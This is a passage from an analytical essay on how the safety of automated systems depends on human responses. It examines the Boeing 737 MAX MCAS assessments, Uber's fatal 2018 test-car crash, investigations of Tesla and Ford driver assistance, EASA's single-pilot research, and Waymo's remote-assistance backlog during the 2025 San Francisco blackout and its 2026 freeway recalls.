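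Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have commanded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column get heavier. But Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever caused the tail to move, so it did not simulate the false sensor reading. In the real aircraft, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. When Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, pilots assessed the hazards in a simulator again, and the rating stayed the same.

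The first crew known to have encountered the fault survived it on a Lion Air flight, the last one the aircraft made before it crashed in Indonesia. After several activations, the captain noticed that the tail was moving by itself. He cut off its motor, switched it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned. The pilots then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes without cutting off the motor, but did not fully counter the last few.

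After that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the motor off. The FAA was again relying on pilots to recognise the fault. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the tail was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Based on the flight data, the motor seems to have been back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then moved the tail again.

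The crew that survived is the best evidence for Boeing's assumption, because they found the right response without special instructions about MCAS. But they found it only after several activations, and a safety assessment depends on nearly every crew responding in time. The NTSB concluded that the crews responded differently from one another on the three flights and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. For this it relied on preliminary accident reports, because Indonesia and Ethiopia were leading the investigations. Its criticism of the simulator tests is better supported, because it is based on Boeing's own safety analysis and what Boeing told the investigators.

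The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and manufacturers of other large airliners should do the same for their own aircraft. The FAA should alert foreign regulators, develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots which of several problems to deal with first, and then require such systems.

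The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. These changes made the aircraft much less dependent on pilots responding quickly to this fault. But they didn't correct the method of assessment, which, as the NTSB had warned in 2019, was still in use for other designs.

Boeing had set out in advance what pilots were supposed to do, so it did not leave their role until late. The failure was mainly that nobody applied existing knowledge. In 1996, an FAA team had reported that the many warnings accompanying a major failure could make it hard for pilots to identify the main problem. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. FAA rules also required alerts to be intelligible when several appeared together.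 Yet Boeing followed the official guidance on pilots' responses, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly and did not make clear how to account for several alerts. The regulator therefore shares responsibility for the untested assumption.

### Uber's last seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. One employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and its operator did:

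| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans a path around an unknown object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
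| 1 | Continues to hold back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected her in time but did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It also made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, so it knew about the hazard and in effect left it to them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

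Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When a situation seemed to require hard braking, the system waited so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. If it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, it then sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

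Uber also turned off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, the Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

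### The operator and the company that relied on her

The operator broke Uber's ban on phone use at the wheel, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

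The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation fits only partly. The stream started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. But she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and may have learned from those trips that she seldom had to intervene.

Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and had to expect that some would break the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used in-car video to identify 18 operators who had violated the phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

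When the operator began training in 2017, each Uber car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted events on a laptop. That September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and the change allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB criticised Uber's decision because it removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator of her duties. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

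It is hard to say how much protection the second person had provided. If two people each miss 20% of hazards and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. The real benefit was probably smaller, because Uber's second employee had a laptop to look at and two colleagues on a long shift may well distract each other. Still, having a colleague in the next seat would deter most people from watching a television show at the wheel.

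Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

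Arizona required companies to file a statement about safety and legal compliance if they tested cars with nobody aboard. Uber did not have to file one because it had an operator in the car. The state counted the operator as a safeguard without asking how Uber would keep operators attentive.

The Tempe crash was mainly a failure to follow known guidance. Experiments on complacency went back decades, and Uber already had a phone policy and cameras that could have helped enforce it. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car. A new camera system warned operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also ended the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. None of these changes required a scientific discovery, but the new tests were also much easier to supervise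 because they were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, require companies testing automated vehicles to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would then review each plan, including how the company would monitor its operators. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before it grants a testing permit. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems. Those reports help regulators learn from crashes, but the order doesn't require companies to show beforehand that their operators can do their job.

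Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in early 2021. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Driver assistance in consumer cars

Uber could train, film and dismiss its operators, whereas a car manufacturer has much less control over its customers. Yet in the United States the manufacturer faces fewer checks before it sells them a car with driver assistance. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA usually steps in only if it suspects a defect after the cars are on the road. When level 2 systems went on sale, no federal standard required manufacturers to show that customers would supervise the systems.

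In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Later that year, the NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes. Both findings can be true, because a car can work as its engineers intended while relying on attention that its driver does not give.

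After Williston, NTSB recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect when drivers were disengaged and alert them. By late 2019, most of them had described their plans, and NTSB rated the overall response acceptable. It had also found the same combination of inattention and overreliance in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California. Tesla's cars mainly checked for force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road. In 2021, the company began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention.

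NHTSA opened a broader investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part, and judged the checks too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

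In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also required supervision, after reports of cars running red lights and driving into opposing lanes. The agency was examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. A car that stops at a red light and then suddenly drives on gives even an attentive driver very little time to react, so better monitoring of the driver's eyes would not solve the problem.

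Ford's BlueCruise shows another limit of driver monitoring. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road, which is more direct than measuring steering force. But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two fatal crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. In January 2025, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 129,000 cars and can lead to a recall.

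According to NHTSA, Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or above, to reduce false detections. Uber had delayed emergency braking for much the same reason. Reducing false alarms is a legitimate aim because sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous, but it leaves the driver and any separate emergency braking system to respond to a stopped car ahead, and the driver may not know this. A safety case for such a system should therefore include tests of how well drivers notice a stopped car at night after a long, uneventful drive.

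These investigations show that regulators learned about drivers' behaviour largely from crashes. In 2016, manufacturers could still argue that there was little evidence about ordinary customers, although laboratory research and Google's trial with its employees had given them reason to worry. The problem at that point was partly that human factors work had been done late. After the NTSB's 2017 recommendations, the problem was public and a remedy was available, so Tesla's reliance on steering force for several more years is better described as ignoring known guidance. The investigations can't determine whether driver assistance has caused more deaths than it has prevented, which would require comparing crash rates on similar roads.

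### One pilot at the controls

Airliner manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. European rules require two pilots for large airliners, so the manufacturers had to approach the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first. EASA commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. A car manufacturer adding a level 2 system in the United States needed no such permission, which is one reason the evidence on drivers came much later.

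The researchers, mainly from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry and surveyed pilots. They also ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. EASA reports that the other took place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 and covered normal flight and equipment failures. In the procedure they tested, the resting pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and receive a briefing.

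To show that one pilot is enough, a manufacturer has to replace everything the second pilot does, including things that no checklist mentions. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) starts with one of these tasks, noticing that the other pilot is ill. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A computer could look for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may also have no inputs to make for long periods of a cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but this would often be too late and would not work on cargo flights without cabin crew.

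The pilot flying alone may also become drowsy. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was resting, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. These reports do not measure the added risk of flying alone, since two pilots can also become drowsy together, although there is then at least a chance that one of them notices.

Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, so the proposed procedure kept the second pilot out of decisions for a while after being woken. Most participants had difficulty following this rule, and several considered it unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the woken pilot was the captain. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave the least time to respond. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the researchers could not say whether a sleeping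 pilot would wake up and put on a mask in that time.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, such as a calculation, but the researchers found no replacement for this kind of discussion. A more basic problem was that healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between toilet visits, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

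Some results were more favourable. The A320 experiment found no effect of grogginess after waking on performance, and crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots already fly alone while a colleague takes a controlled rest, a nap of up to 45 minutes. This makes the proposal less radical than it sounds, but does not show that one pilot can safely fly alone for more than three times as long.

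Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that flying with one pilot at the controls would cause more accidents. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so better equipment might change the conclusion. The burden of proof differed from that in Boeing's assessment of MCAS. Boeing could assume that pilots would respond correctly, whereas here the lack of evidence about people was enough to withhold approval. In this case, researchers studied human limits early and took known research into account.

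*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025 that EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. That June, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reported that the agency had concluded it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. EASA has since shifted its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" technology for aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls. The European aviation safety plan sets the timetable for this work, and EASA expected to publish a full revision towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027.

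## Robotaxis when many need help at once

A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, has nobody aboard who can take over, whereas an airliner with one pilot at the controls would still have a second pilot asleep on board. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs several thousand robotaxis in American cities. Each car sends questions to remote staff when the software's confidence is low, but the staff do not watch every car continuously. A small team can serve a large fleet this way as long as few cars need help at the same moment, but on the evening of 20 December 2025, far too many cars in San Francisco needed it at once.

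### How a car requests help

In remote assistance, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle controls its own motion, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other developers describe much the same procedure.

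When a car's software can't confidently resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends an assistant a request with a view of the scene and, in some systems, a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan, suggests another path or answers a question. The software compares the response with what the sensors currently detect and decides whether to act on it. At Waymo, the assistant then returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

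Assistants at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see the software's planned actions. Motional's assistants can use the exterior cameras but not the ones in the cabin. Waymo's assistants answer questions ranging from whether a car is clean to how it can get around an obstacle. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and rejoined the traffic.

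Most of the companies rule out remote driving, but Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its staff may take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

This arrangement avoids much of the trouble that people have with monitoring, since nobody has to watch a screen for a rare fault. But the assistant has not followed the journey, so they have to make sense of an unfamiliar junction, usually within seconds. The car also has to detect that it needs help, because nobody is monitoring it.

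### What the car does while it waits

Waymo says its assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car remains in control while it waits, and its software usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Motional's cars come to a safe stop before they request help. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can drive on to a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants.

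In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith wants the SAE standard to set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, the state in which a car stops when it can't continue. He argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

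That would be awkward for a company selling driverless rides, because a level 3 car depends on a person to take over. But an assistant who can only give advice doesn't fit that role well, so the label is disputable. Smith's practical point holds whichever level applies. If the car can't clear the junction until someone answers, the number of people available to answer is part of its safety design.

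### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police directed traffic at some junctions. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from the assistants before crossing. This caused few difficulties early in the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain later told the city's supervisors that the scale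 of the blackout and the software's caution at dark junctions had become a problem as evening came. The cars sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and some cars waited in the road.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more cars than Waymo had in the city. One car could stop several times, so it is safer to count stops. The cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals they crossed, although some stops may have had other causes.

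SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged that San Francisco's own records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency services.

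As the streets filled with stopped cars, emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A firefighter who can't get through may have to leave a car where it is or find another way to move it.

Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a company representative at a January hearing spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo at first claimed its data on the stops was confidential, but later released it.

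### Explanations for the backlog

Waymo attributed the problem to out-of-date rules for confirmation checks. It had introduced the rules as a precaution in the service's early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Within days of the blackout, it began updating the whole fleet so that cars would have information about regional outages and cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

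Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed Waymo's operations more than its software. He told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He warned that thousands of robotaxis might have blocked the roads if it had been an earthquake.

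Waymo's own description of a backlog supports the first part of Koopman's criticism. His case for an earlier suspension is also reasonable, but it depends on how soon the company could have foreseen the trouble. The cars handled the first hours fairly well, and a 20-minute power cut would hardly justify suspending the service. A company would need to decide in advance how many unanswered requests, or how long a wait, should trigger a suspension.

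Smith wrote before Waymo had published its account, and he labelled his explanations as speculation. The outage might have cut all wireless communication, so the cars could not receive help. Or the assistants might have reached the cars, but the software might have rejected all their suggestions. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

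The spike in requests that Waymo later described fits the last of these best, but it doesn't show that the sorting was poor. Ten people can fall behind even with an excellent system if enough cars request help at once. Lost communication may still have played a part, since Axios reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention this or indicate that many cars were rejecting advice.

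Smith observed in the published images that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he had seen the same thing himself. The order in which assistants answer requests can therefore matter as much as their speed. Suppose one stopped car has four others stuck behind it, and all five have sent requests. If an assistant who takes 30 seconds per request answers the four at the back first, no car moves for two minutes. Answering the front car first may free them all. Waymo explained in its letter that it matches requests to assistants with the right qualifications, but not how it ranks the requests.

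### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening, but an invented example shows how quickly a team can fall behind. Suppose ten assistants support a fleet of 1,000 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 1,200. On an ordinary evening, the cars send 500 an hour, or one per car every two hours, which the team can easily handle.

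Then the traffic lights fail and the cars send 3,000 requests an hour. That is one per car every 20 minutes, which doesn't seem excessive when junctions across the city are dark. The backlog now grows by 1,800 an hour. After 30 minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 45 minutes while the team handles those ahead of it.

This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a car waiting for an answer can't reach the next junction and send another request. If each moving car sends three requests an hour, about 470 cars will be waiting after 30 minutes. The number will level off at about 600, most of the fleet, because the 400 cars still moving will then send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the team can answer. Each new request will wait about half an hour.

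This barely shows up in averages. In the simpler version, suppose the lights come back after half an hour and requests return to 500 an hour. The team then reduces the backlog by 700 requests an hour and clears it in another 77 minutes. Over the whole day, the cars send only about 550 requests an hour on average, less than half of what the team can handle, and about five out of six requests are answered almost at once. The company could truthfully say that its assistants were busy less than half the time and typically replied within seconds.

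A staffing ratio doesn't show this surge in demand either. The fleet has one assistant per 100 cars before, during and after the blackout, but the power cut makes all the cars in the area need help more often at the same time. A company that plans as if cars ran into difficulty independently of each other will have too few assistants during a blackout.

The company could keep up with 3,000 requests an hour by having 25 assistants on duty instead of ten. Ten assistants could also manage it if they took only 12 seconds per request, though they would probably make more mistakes. Or the software could learn to settle 60% of the cases itself, which is the kind of change Waymo made after the blackout. The company could also take 600 cars off the road, which would cut requests to 1,200 an hour. This works best at the start, because half an hour later hundreds of cars have stopped and may need an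 answer, or a retrieval crew, before they can leave.

Zoox's letter describes something close to this last measure. The company monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers work to another centre. These rules are sensible, but Zoox did not report how they had performed in an emergency as large as San Francisco's.

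### What the companies disclose

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to say how many assistants it has on duty. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Not all 70 can answer every request, because Waymo certifies them for particular tasks, and the total includes a senior US team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Waymo's fleet had grown by about half by November, so the February ratio may no longer apply.

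The companies' letters and their answers to follow-up questions from Markey's staff give some other details:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised live work |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car, 80 ms to car | About 60 days |
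| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Qualification programme, few details |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Classroom and driving, then simulated cases |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Certification for each task, renewed every six months |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | In line with California's rules, with regular tests |

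The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that none of the companies disclosed how often assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a team is large enough. Waymo objected that the raw number of requests would be misleading because the software resolves most of them before a person answers. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that a person answers. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but those percentages do not show how many interactions there were.

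Markey's office emphasizes the delays in the table, particularly Waymo's slower connection to the Philippines. But the research it cites on the danger of a 300-millisecond delay concerns remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped at a junction, waiting for permission to cross. The wait for a free assistant can be thousands of times longer, and the companies say much less about it.

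Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, saw the blackout as a reason to regulate how companies use remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A short, useful rule might require a company to show how long its cars would wait if, say, a third of a city's traffic lights failed during the evening rush.

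### A wrong answer to a car's question

All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The NTSB has been investigating the incident.

The assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. If the software requests a fact it can't establish itself, it has much less to check the answer against. The assistant's judgement is then a single point of failure, and adding assistants would do little to fix that. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, a combination that deserves scrutiny when a long queue puts pressure on them to answer quickly. There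 is no evidence that such pressure contributed to the school bus case.

### Closed freeway lanes

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, six times around Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating them on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

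The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. The last three apparently involved the cars that drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

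On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the decision on 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped its freeway trips in the rest of the country too, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

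Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each seems to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo corrected the second fault with new software before it filed the recall. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on the freeway fault and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes.

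We do not know whether remote assistance played any part in these incidents. Neither Paoletto nor Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions it, but news reports could easily leave out such a detail. If the software failed to recognise a construction zone, the car may never have requested help, and even a large team of idle assistants would have made no difference. A car may also have requested help and received an answer that was too late or wrong. The DMV or Waymo could settle this by publishing records of what each car sent and received.

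Waymo must prove that its driverless cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways. It plans to continue testing with a trained specialist, in effect a safety driver, in each car.

The recall over hand signals also bears on the changes Waymo made after the blackout. When traffic lights fail, police often direct traffic themselves, as they did in San Francisco. A car that crosses dark junctions more decisively sends fewer requests for help, so the people who answer them have fewer chances to notice an officer's raised hand. No source connects the December 2025 software update with the fault behind the November recall. Still, a company that shortens its queue by reducing requests has to check which problems people noticed while answering them.

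### What emergency services can require

California's new rules, which came out in spring 2026, let emergency officials electronically order a company's whole fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that ignore an order risk permit restrictions or suspension. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set new standards for remote operations staff.

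Such an order avoids the telephone queue and would stop more cars from driving into a blocked district, but it is less certain to clear the cars already there. A car waiting for an assistant's answer at a dark junction can leave within two minutes only if it can move without that answer or its request goes to the front of the queue. The companies therefore need to decide in advance what their cars may do without help.

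Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run robotaxis in Austin, passed its own law in 2025. Companies must obtain state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles, including how to reach the company's support staff and how to get a car off the road. Such a plan is useful when a single car breaks down, but San Francisco's dispatchers also knew which number to call and still had to wait.

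### The crash record

Waymo has a good record on crashes despite these disruptions. By the company's own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Rivers notes that by September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

In their published comparisons, Waymo's researchers count the company's crashes per mile, whoever was at fault. They estimate the human rate from police reports and traffic volumes, and adjust it to match the places and types of road where Waymo's cars drive, because crash rates in a quiet suburb and a city centre are very different. The company has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are rare enough that a few more or fewer would change the percentage. But a difference of this size is unlikely to come entirely from the choice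 of comparison.

The 127 million miles cover driving through September 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so the 90% figure is limited evidence about safety in freeway construction zones. Remote assistants also helped the cars during those miles. The record is therefore evidence that the cars and their staff are safe together on ordinary days, but not of how safe the cars would be without the staff.

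Crash statistics also leave out the kind of harm the blackout caused. If a stopped car delays an ambulance for 40 minutes and the patient gets worse, that does not count as a crash. To weigh this harm against the crashes that robotaxis avoid, a city would need to know how often robotaxis and human-driven cars each delay emergency vehicles, since ordinary traffic also jammed San Francisco that evening. A large reduction in serious crashes could well outweigh a rare bad night. But a city need not accept such nights to get fewer crashes, because a better plan for power cuts would not make the cars more likely to crash.

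### Late planning or a technical limit

Waymo gave its assistants more attention than some early ship projects gave their future operators. By December 2025, it had several centres, separate qualifications for different tasks, and regular retraining. That year, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo's summary of the audit covers training, daily operations and whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving, but does not mention a test with hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

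Waymo was late to plan for how the team's workload would change as the fleet grew. The company acknowledged that it was only now adapting its confirmation rules to its "current scale". It had reasons to do so earlier. Before California approved its commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended planning for emergencies. Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for plans that covered lost communications and overwhelmed assistants.

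Waymo's trouble during the blackout looks mostly like a failure of planning. The limit was partly technical, since better software would have needed fewer confirmations, and Waymo's main response was to change the software. But the company could start rolling out that change within days, so it does not seem to have required a major advance. Until the software needed fewer confirmations, Waymo could have limited the number of cars to what its assistants could support.

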